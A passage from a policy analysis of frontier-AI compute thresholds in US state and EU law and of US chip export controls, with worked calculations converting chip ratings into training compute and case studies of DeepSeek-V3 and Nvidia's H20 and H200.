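| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | $500 million a year for the framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
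| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports and registration | $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, yearly independent audit | $500 million a year for the framework and audit | Enacted in mid-2026; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| US outbound-investment rule | 10^23 and 10^25 | American investors notify the Treasury above the lower line and may not invest above the higher one | None | In force since 2 January 2025 |

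The AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York closely resemble one another. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces Illinois's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations to the federal order, which is no longer in force. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly audits. California's law aims to prevent catastrophic risk, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, includes harm that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the starting date for New York's law.

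The revenue test counts the income of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a model above 10^26 but little income would still have to publish transparency reports in California, but not a safety framework. The EU applies its full set of duties to such a company. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation.

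Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. In practice, this covers every major developer in the world.

The Treasury Department's outbound-investment rule has a different purpose, which is to keep American money and expertise from helping Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, develop sensitive technology. The ban on investment applies above 10^24 operations if the company trains its system mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The 2023 executive order also had a lower threshold for biological models, at 10^23, whereas the EU and state laws have none. American investors have to find out how much compute the Chinese company used, which may be hard for an outsider. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Treasury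 to write new regulations within 450 days, so the rule's figures may change.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for training-compute thresholds, which Bommasani and colleagues largely accept in their report for California, can be set out in four steps:

1. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. A developer can estimate the compute before training ends.
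3. Few developers spend enough to reach a high threshold.
4. Regulators can therefore use the threshold to choose which models to examine first.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, attribute this to synthetic data, training methods that rely heavily on inference, and models that reason at length before answering. They still consider training compute the best available indicator of capability before release, but recommend against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute each year. They think a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time.

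The EU's two-week notice rule depends on whether developers can estimate their compute in advance. These estimates are less reliable for post-training, since a developer may decide to extend it after seeing how the model performs.

Heim and Koessler's case rests partly on outside checks that are possible but not yet in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to confirm reported compute totals or discover unreported training runs, so officials depend on developers' own figures. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues suggest comparing estimates based on chip use with estimates based on model design, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters.

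When the EU agreed on its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, only a handful of models had passed it. How many developers reach a threshold depends heavily on when lawmakers set it, because the same amount of compute becomes cheaper every year.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what they want a threshold to achieve before choosing one. They mention the number of users as another possible measure, which would suit rules about a model's effects on society better than rules about dangerous capabilities.

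### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker criticises compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also argues that many improvements to a model add nothing to its training compute total. If she is right, a developer can stay below a threshold without making its model any safer.

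Defenders of thresholds reply that a filter does not need to measure risk. A clinic may invite everyone over 50 for a cancer test even though age is a poor guide to who has cancer. The test identifies who has it, so the age limit only has to include most of the people who need testing without placing too great a burden on everyone else.

This reply is convincing as long as a proper examination follows and harmless models can be exempted. EU law provides for both, but the exemption is narrow. When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it must supply evidence such as benchmark results. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risk. The provider must also meet all its duties while officials consider the argument. The state laws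 define any model above 10^26 as a frontier model and give developers no similar procedure for showing that a model is harmless.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the EU threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited staff and needs a clear cutoff to decide where to spend its time. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

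The clinic comparison works less well for dangerous models that stay below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. But officials must first notice the model, and its provider does not have to notify them. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where a model gains its abilities in ways the training count leaves out, and the filter argument does not rebut it in those cases. The filter argument is a better reply to the complaint that the threshold covers some harmless models, provided their number stays manageable.

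### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Its median estimates are 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The paper studies 10^26 because a US export rule on model weights used that threshold at the time, but the forecast applies equally to the state laws.

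They began with the total compute available for AI. One estimate had it growing 3.4-fold a year and another, based on past training runs, 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold, and acknowledged that this weighting was subjective. They then assumed developers would use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, research and other uses.

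The forecast divided training compute among models using a pattern fitted to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Models within a factor of ten of the largest had received about 90% of the compute. The forecast also varied the share going to the single largest run between 5% and 50%. A low share lets many developers train models of similar size, which raises the count. The forecast used 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

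| Median forecast (90% interval) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their intervals. This is limited evidence, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. The figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better check. The method estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, against 24 in Epoch's data, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest run in advance.

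The database includes only notable models, such as those with many citations, a million users or a high training cost, so the medians are probably too low. The legal count could be lower than the forecast because some of the models will never go on sale in the EU, and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model.

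In April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26. By mid-2026, Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful exceeded 10^26. That fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2025, but developers would have to release several more in the second half of 2026 to reach even the bottom of the range for that year. The firm also cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027. If that means the end of the year, it is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 27 to 81. The number of models above 10^26 therefore seems to be growing more slowly than their median forecast, though any count depends on outside estimates because developers rarely publish their training compute.

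Even the low end of the forecast is far from the 10 to 20 models that Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues want a threshold to identify. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest existing model would come much closer. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer would not know years in advance whether its model would pass the threshold, and the regulator would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which its owner may want to keep secret. A relative threshold would also exempt older types of model as the frontier advanced, even if they remained dangerous.

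The Commission can raise the EU threshold without a new law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to move it to 10^26 and review it regularly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note listing a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25.

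## Converting chips into training runs: a worked calculation

An export rating gives the speed of one chip, while a safety threshold gives the size of a whole training run. Converting one into the other takes three more numbers: how many chips the developer uses, for how long, and what share of their peak rate the chips achieve. The European Commission's guidelines contain the formula, for providers who estimate training compute from their hardware:

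operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is in operations per second and the time is in seconds. Anyone who has only a chip's export rating can work back to the peak rate:

peak rate = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12

For the H200, this gives 15,832 ÷ 16 = 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The Commission uses almost the same figure, 989 trillion, for the H100 in one of its examples.

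The shortcut is reliable only when the chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves. For the hypothetical chip rated 2,400 in the section on export ratings, it gives 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is 50% more than the chip can do. The datasheet is a better source for the speed of such a chip.

### The standard case

The calculations below assume 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation and a 90-day run, which are all ordinary values. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, say most leading runs last two to four months, and give a utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak performance because they wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish.

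Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At 35% utilisation, a chip does as much work in that time as it would in 2,721,600 seconds at full speed, or about 31.5 days. An H200 therefore performs

989.5 × 10^12 × 2,721,600 ≈ 2.69 × 10^21 operations

and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 37,100 of them.

The H20's specifications come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argued in April 2025 for stopping the chip's sale to China. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by its number of bits gives a rating of 2,368, so the shortcut works.

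| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Peak rate at 16 bits, per second | 989.5 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Operations in the standard case | 2.69 × 10^21 | 4.03 × 10^20 |
| Chips for a run of 10^25 | 3,700 | 24,800 |
| Chips for a run of 10^26 | 37,100 | 248,000 |

A developer needs 6.7 H20s to match one H200, which is the ratio of their TPP ratings. The same rule holds for any pair of chips, so it is often easier to add up ratings than to count chips of each type. In the standard case, a training run of 10^26 operations takes chips with a combined TPP of about 588 million, and a run of 10^25 takes about 59 million. The November 2026 data-centre limit of 12 million is about a fiftieth of the TPP needed for the 10^26 run.

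A well-documented run gives some support for the 35% utilisation figure. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 30.84 million H100-hours, which would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the chip's peak 16-bit rate. Erben and his colleagues calculate from the model's design that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the simple method and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed one, which implies a utilisation of 35% to 37%. Meta had 16,384 chips and experienced engineers, so a less practised developer might do worse.

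### How far the answer moves

Each assumption can change the number of chips by a factor of about two. The table shows the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations as the assumptions vary within the range that Erben and his colleagues report.

| Change from the standard case | H200s | H20s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,100 | 248,000 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 65,000 | 434,000 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 21,700 | 145,000 |
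| 60 days | 55,700 | 372,000 |
| 120 days | 27,800 | 186,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 18,600 | 124,000 |
| 20% utilisation and 60 days | 97,500 | 652,000 |
| 60% utilisation, 120 days and 8-bit numbers | 8,100 | 54,300 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 12, so a statement such as "10^26 operations takes 37,000 H200s" is accurate only to within a factor of three or four in either direction, unless the speaker also gives the utilisation, duration and bit length. A developer that has finished its run knows all three and can estimate its compute much more accurately. Erben and his colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sevilla and others, which found that estimates from hardware and estimates from a model's design usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two.

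The 8-bit row assumes that the chips work twice as fast on the shorter numbers and keep the same utilisation. Because the training count ignores bit length, half the hardware then reaches the legal threshold, though the model may not be as good. Erben and his colleagues report that, at least for 16 and 32 bits, the longer numbers produce only a marginally better model for the same number of operations.

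Training time is the easiest variable to change. Over a full year, 9,200 H200s or 61,000 H20s would reach 10^26. Few developers would want to wait that long, since the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. Erben and his colleagues think runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year.

The table also gives both chips the same utilisation, which probably overstates the H20's performance. A group of 248,000 chips has more connections to manage than a group of 37,000, and more chips that can fail. If the H20s managed only 25%, the run would need about 348,000 of them. Ratings can mislead in the same way in comparisons between manufacturers. McGuire reports DeepSeek's finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's chip of the H100 and H200 generation, although its rating is about 80% as high. In the formula, that would mean a utilisation of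 roughly 26% for the 910C if the Nvidia chip gets 35%.

Reinforcement learning lowers average utilisation further because so much of it is inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and, in different places, 5% to 20% or 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If a developer spends half of its 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half on pre-training at 35%, the average falls to about 16%, and the run needs about 84,000 H200s for 90 days instead of 37,100.

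### A limit on the chip puts no ceiling on the run

Lowering the permitted rating means a developer has to buy more chips, but the formula sets no upper limit on how many. About 368,000 data-centre chips rated just under 1,600, which entry 3A090 does not cover at any performance density, would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Using H20s instead of H200s costs more and takes more electricity. IFP puts the price of an H20 at roughly $12,000, so 248,000 of them cost about $3 billion. An H200 does the work of 6.7 H20s, so H20s would be cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic only if an H200 cost more than $80,000, and H200s sell for well under that. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and the H20 at 400 watts, so the H200s in the standard case need 26 megawatts and the H20s need 99 megawatts, before cooling.

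A wealthy company can pay both bills. IFP estimated in April 2025 that Chinese firms already held about a million H20s and had ordered 1.3 million more. One million H20s could in principle perform 4 × 10^26 operations in the standard case, enough for four runs at the American states' threshold. The real total would be much lower, because several competing firms owned the chips and used many of them to serve customers. Still, something other than the per-chip limit kept those firms below 10^26 operations.

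According to McGuire, the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. At 35% utilisation, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. McGuire also describes a scenario in which four Chinese companies each receive 750,000 H200s in a year. Each could perform 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

The US supercomputer rule described earlier limits groups of chips. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the rule's limit of 200 million billion 32-bit operations per second, and that they would fit easily within the volume it sets, 41,600 cubic feet. In the standard case, a cluster of just under 2,700 H20s performs about 1.1 × 10^24 operations and would need more than two years to reach 10^25, so the rule is a real constraint if officials enforce it. The 2,700 figure uses the H20's rate in TF32, an Nvidia format with a 32-bit label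 but a precision closer to 16 bits. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate, the limit would be about 4,500 chips.

Conversely, a regulator who receives a training-compute figure of 10^25 operations cannot tell whether the developer used 3,700 H200s or 24,800 H20s, or whether it bought, rented or smuggled the chips.

The two rules also apply at different moments and to different people. An exporter rates the chip before selling it, and the rule concerns that one sale. A training run can draw on chips that many sellers delivered to several owners over several years. The Commission's guidelines allow for this by letting a provider apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results. If a developer rents 10,000 H200s for 60 days from one company and then 40,000 H20s for 30 days from another, both at 35% utilisation, the calculation is

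- H200s: 10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.80 × 10^25
- H20s: 40,000 × 148 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 2,592,000 ≈ 0.54 × 10^25

The total of 2.3 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but only the developer can calculate it. Neither landlord would know from its own records that the total was above the threshold, nor would the exporter that sold the chips.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported unusually full details of the training run, so both metrics can be checked against it. The run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 57 days if every chip ran throughout.

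The hardware formula, with the standard 35% at the H800's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion, gives about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* makes an independent estimate from the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

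6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The two estimates are within 10% of each other, and both are about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a thirtieth of the states' 10^26. The calculation uses only V3's active parameters. With all 671 billion, the same formula gives 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. Erben and his colleagues say that only active parameters should count, since the others are not used to process a given token.

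Epoch AI's utilisation estimate is about 23%, lower than the 35% above because it divides the same achieved speed by a different peak speed. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI uses the chip's 8-bit peak and assumes the slower plug-in version of the H800. The 35% figure uses the 16-bit peak of the faster version, so each percentage is meaningful only alongside its own peak speed.

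Neither metric stopped or flagged the run. Nvidia had designed the H800 with slower links to comply with the first chip rule, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy it for nearly seven months in 2023, as IFP notes. The government ordered Nvidia to stop selling it to China that October, but the order did not affect chips already there. V3 also used too little training compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It used more than the Act's lower threshold of 10^23, so its provider has the lighter duties, but has until August 2027 to comply because V3 was released before August 2025.

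Counting later training does not change this. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, uncertain by a factor of two because DeepSeek did not publish the number of questions in each batch. If the second phase was as large, the total for R1, including V3's training, is about 4.5 × 10^24, still less than half of 10^25.

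IFP thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably broke the supercomputer rule. It calculates that 2,048 H800s run at about five times the permitted speed. I think a violation is plausible at most, because the answer again depends on which 32-bit rate officials would use.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) takes V3 as evidence that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress in the countries they target. It compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours used to train Llama 3.1, which V3 matched or beat on benchmarks. The comparison shows how much chip time better methods can save, but it is weaker evidence about chip controls because the rule then in force had left the H800 as fast at arithmetic as the H100. Completing the same run in 57 days on H20s would have taken about 13,700 chips, assuming DeepSeek could have kept them equally busy.

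The slower links did hamper DeepSeek. In each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers, every token goes through eight sub-networks, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI calculates that sending the data to them over the cluster's ordinary network would have taken more than 11 days for one step alone, and that all the steps together could easily have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating, and by arranging the sub-networks so that those on nearby chips tended to work on the same tokens. Good engineering therefore recovered much of the utilisation that the 2022 rule took out of the formula, but it cannot raise the peak rate, which the current rule limits.

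### The experiments that the published figure leaves out

Many people doubted DeepSeek's numbers when they became widely known in January 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the pre-training run cost about $5.3 million, which seemed far too little for a model of that quality. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had under-reported its chip-hours. The reported hours fit the model's design and the size of its training data, and if anything they are high.

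A better objection is that the $5.3 million leaves out the cost of staff, failed runs and the smaller experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to build when developing V3. A later Epoch AI analysis suggests how large that omission may be. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

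If V3's share was in the same range, DeepSeek spent between $23 million and $55 million on compute to develop it. At the same utilisation, that would be 1.5 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. Both estimates are rough, and the operations estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI's figures are shares of spending on all the models a company released over about a year. Research jobs keep chips less busy than a final run does, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

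The objection matters little for the training count, because providers may leave such experiments out of the EU total, so V3 stays below 10^25 however many there were. It matters more for the chip rules, because a developer also needs chips for its experiments, and by Epoch AI's figures the final run takes only a tenth to a quarter of the compute budget. A company that owned just the 37,100 H200s of the standard case could train a model of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it would have no chips left over for the experiments needed to work out how.

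## The H20 and H200: what happens when the chip test leaves out memory

The conversion from chips to training runs uses only a chip's arithmetic speed, so an H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100. But the H20 is often slightly faster at generating text with a trained model, because Nvidia kept its memory fast while cutting its arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rule. This was legal because the rule had no test for memory speed. From late 2024, US officials tried several ways to address this.

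### Why writing text takes fast memory

A chip reads a model's parameters from memory once to process a whole prompt, but it has to read them again for every token of the answer. The storage inside the processor holds only tens of megabytes, too little to keep the parameters between tokens.

Two formulas give a rough time for each stage:

prompt time = 2 × parameters × prompt tokens ÷ arithmetic speed

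answer time = answer tokens × model size ÷ memory bandwidth

A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits occupies 70 GB, and a chip serving one user must read all of it from memory to write each token. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 has 3,350 GB/s and can write at most 48. Writing 57 tokens takes about 8 trillion operations, under 3% of what the H20 can do in a second at 8 bits. The H100 can do far more arithmetic, but the extra capacity sits idle while the chip waits for memory.

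Prompt length matters too. The table compares the two chips on a short question with a long answer and on a long document with a short answer, assuming both chips reach their peak speeds.

| Job for the 70 GB model | Chip | Prompt | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens in, 2,000 out | H20 | 0.2 s | 35.0 s | 35.2 s |
| 500 tokens in, 2,000 out | H100 | Under 0.1 s | 41.8 s | 41.8 s |
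| 20,000 tokens in, 400 out | H20 | 9.5 s | 7.0 s | 16.5 s |
| 20,000 tokens in, 400 out | H100 | 1.4 s | 8.4 s | 9.8 s |

The H100 takes 19% longer on the question, and the H20 takes 68% longer on the document. On these assumptions, the H20 is faster whenever the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. Real chips don't reach either peak speed, so the ratio is only a guide. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which puts them well within the range where the H20 is faster.

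When a chip serves many users, the amount of memory matters as well as its speed, because the chip has to store every conversation's history. If each history takes 1 GB, the H20's 96 GB of memory can hold the 70 GB model and 26 conversations, while the H100's 80 GB can hold the model and 10. To write one new token for every conversation, a chip has to read everything it holds, which takes either of them about 24 milliseconds. The H20 therefore writes roughly 1,080 tokens a second and the H100 roughly 420.

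The gap is that wide only because the model nearly fills the H100's memory. The H100 is faster when the model is small and conversations are short. With 7 billion parameters in 7 GB and conversation histories of 0.1 GB, either chip can serve hundreds of users at once, and it uses each parameter hundreds of times before discarding it. Arithmetic speed then limits the H20 to about 21,000 tokens a second, while the H100 reaches about 30,600.

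An operator that owns both kinds of chip can divide the work, with the H100s reading the prompts and the H20s writing the answers.

### How the H20 passes the chip test

The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off. The table compares it with the fastest version of the H100 and with the H200, which is an H100 with better memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
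|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 148 | 989.5 | 989.5 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Link speed to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

A data-centre chip rated between 1,600 and 2,400 falls outside entry 3A090 if its density is below 3.2. The H20 meets both conditions, though its rating is only 32 points below 2,400. If Nvidia had left enough circuits on to reach 2,400, the density threshold would have dropped to 1.6 and the chip would have fallen under paragraph "b", which requires notice to the government before a sale to China.

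The size of the H20's die also helps keep it out of paragraph "b". With the same rating on less than 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2 and the paragraph would have covered it. The density test therefore worked as officials intended, but it compares only arithmetic with area. For every thousand 16-bit operations, the H20 can fetch 27 bytes from memory, while the H100 can fetch only 3.4. Nvidia also gave the H20 the H100's full link speed. The government had stopped limiting link speed a year after the first rule.

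ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the H20, described the chip as comparable to the H100 but with slightly more memory. The H20 does have slightly more memory, but the H100 is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic.

The usual figure for the H20's advantage over the H100 at inference is about 20%. IFP takes it from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which published it in November 2023. Nvidia was not yet selling the H20, so the figure must be a projection from specifications rather than a test result. It almost exactly matches the 19% gap in memory bandwidth, as one would expect if SemiAnalysis assumed the chip would spend its time generating answers. The H100 would perform better on long documents, or when running a small model for hundreds of users. IFP accepts that the H100 is much better for pre-training.

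Chinese buyers had no domestic chip as good as the H20. Based on the figures IFP cites, Huawei's Ascend 910C would be about half as fast at inference.

### What an order of 1.3 million H20s amounts to

In early April 2025, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. IFP divided this sum by the price of an H20 to get its estimate of 1.3 million chips.

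In the standard case, with 90 days at 35% utilisation, an H20 performs 4.03 × 10^20 operations, so the whole order would perform

1.3 million × 4.03 × 10^20 ≈ 5.2 × 10^26 operations

That is five runs at the American states' threshold, or 52 at the EU's. About 195,000 H100s could do the same.

IFP called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip data centre, which was then the largest in the world. But Colossus used H100s, which are more powerful than the chips in the order, so the order works out to about the same total processing power as Colossus. Because IFP compared the number of chips, its figure exaggerates what the buyers could have trained.

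For inference, though, the order was larger than the comparison suggests. The H20s had a combined memory bandwidth of 5.2 billion GB/s, which would take about 1.55 million H100s to match. That is about eight times the 195,000 H100s needed to match the three companies' order in arithmetic performance, and the export rating reflects only arithmetic.

### Memory controls, and the letter about the H20

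In December 2024 the government began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor. The control targeted Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which needed foreign memory for their own accelerators. IFP reports that the plan leaked nearly six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

A Chinese company could no longer buy the memory on its own, but it could buy 96 GB of it attached to an H20. The exemption had some logic, because the maker fixes the memory permanently in the package and a buyer cannot move it to a Chinese chip. Chinese manufacturers therefore could not use the H20 as a source of parts, but buyers could still use the H20 itself.

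IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. Officials could control any data-centre chip packaged with memory that would be restricted if sold separately, which would let them reuse existing definitions. Or they could add memory bandwidth to the test in entry 3A090, which would be easier to adjust as chips improved. IFP generally preferred adjustable rules but said the Bureau was best placed to choose.

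IFP also argued that the government could block the order without a new rule, because the restrictions on Chinese supercomputers already covered a cluster of about 2,700 H20s. To stay below that size, the three buyers would have had to build nearly 500 separate clusters. As evidence that Tencent, one of the buyers, had already broken the rule, IFP cited its model Hunyuan-Large, which reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Training it on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken between four and nine months, probably close to nine, or nine and a half at the standard 35% utilisation.

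The evidence about Tencent is suggestive but incomplete. Tencent mentioned H20s in the files it published with the model, but the instructions covered only fine-tuning. IFP inferred the size of the cluster by assuming that Tencent would not have waited nine months.

Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun to require a licence for H20 exports to China, citing the risk that the chips could end up in a supercomputer. The Bureau imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence for particular goods without changing the public control list. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Press reports later put the limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 GB/s, about a third of what the H20 has.

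This was the first time the government had required a licence for a data-centre chip because of its memory and links. The government can issue a letter faster than a rule, but other companies cannot read the letter, so a competitor has to rely on press reports or ask the Bureau whether its own chip needs a licence. ITIF reported that the decision cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

The requirement blocked sales for only a few months. The US government halted H20 exports in April and reversed the decision in August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it allowed them to export. By August the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it at the end of that month.

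### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and has 43% more memory bandwidth, so it suits both training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into a rule the following month. Case-by-case review is open to chips for China and Macau that fall below two limits:

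- a total processing performance of 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s

DRAM is ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a fast version of it. The Bureau's examples of chips within the limits are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is rated at about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials appear to have set the limits just above the chips they wanted to allow. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

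To qualify, a chip must be below both limits. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins them with "or", and some readers have taken the rule that way, but the rule's text uses "and" each time. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, also lists both as requirements. A chip with a rating of 40,000 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s therefore does not qualify, though it would if the rule used "or".

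The Bureau's definition of memory bandwidth covers both memory in the chip's package and separate memory on the circuit board, such as the graphics memory in gaming cards. It excludes only memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices, whose bandwidth counts towards the link speed instead. The applicant must report the link speed, but the rule sets no limit on it. A designer could in principle move some memory traffic onto the links to get under 6,500 GB/s, although an official reviewing the application would see both figures.

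The memory limit also doesn't cover chips like the H20, because it applies only to chips that need a licence and the H20 falls outside entry 3A090. A chip with the same rating and even faster memory would fall outside the entry too, so officials would have to send another letter to stop a company from selling that chip.

### The conditions for a licence

An applicant who wants case-by-case review has to meet conditions besides the two limits, mainly on quantity, supply, testing and buyers.

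The exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule measures both amounts in total processing performance, from the start of US sales to the date of the application. Because it compares shipments of the same product, the result for a single chip is the same as counting units. A company that designed a chip in this class only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, would have no American sales of it and so could not export any under this policy. The Bureau also limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

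The maker must also show that the exports will not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for American customers.

The laboratory that tests each shipment must have no financial stake in the sale, and it chooses the samples itself. It checks the chip's rating, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity against the application. The Bureau can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time. The applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

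The buyer may not use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, or give remote access to users with those purposes. The applicant has to describe the physical security of the site and list any customers in China or seven other places who will rent the chips remotely. A cloud company that buys the chips must agree not to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the applicant has not named, unless the Bureau allows it.

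Washington also takes 25% of the proceeds through a tariff. The chips enter the United States for testing, the importer pays the tariff, and the chips then go on to China. IAPS notes that the tariff applies only to the H200 and the MI325X, and suggests that the government will not approve any others.

### The Commerce Department's case and its critics

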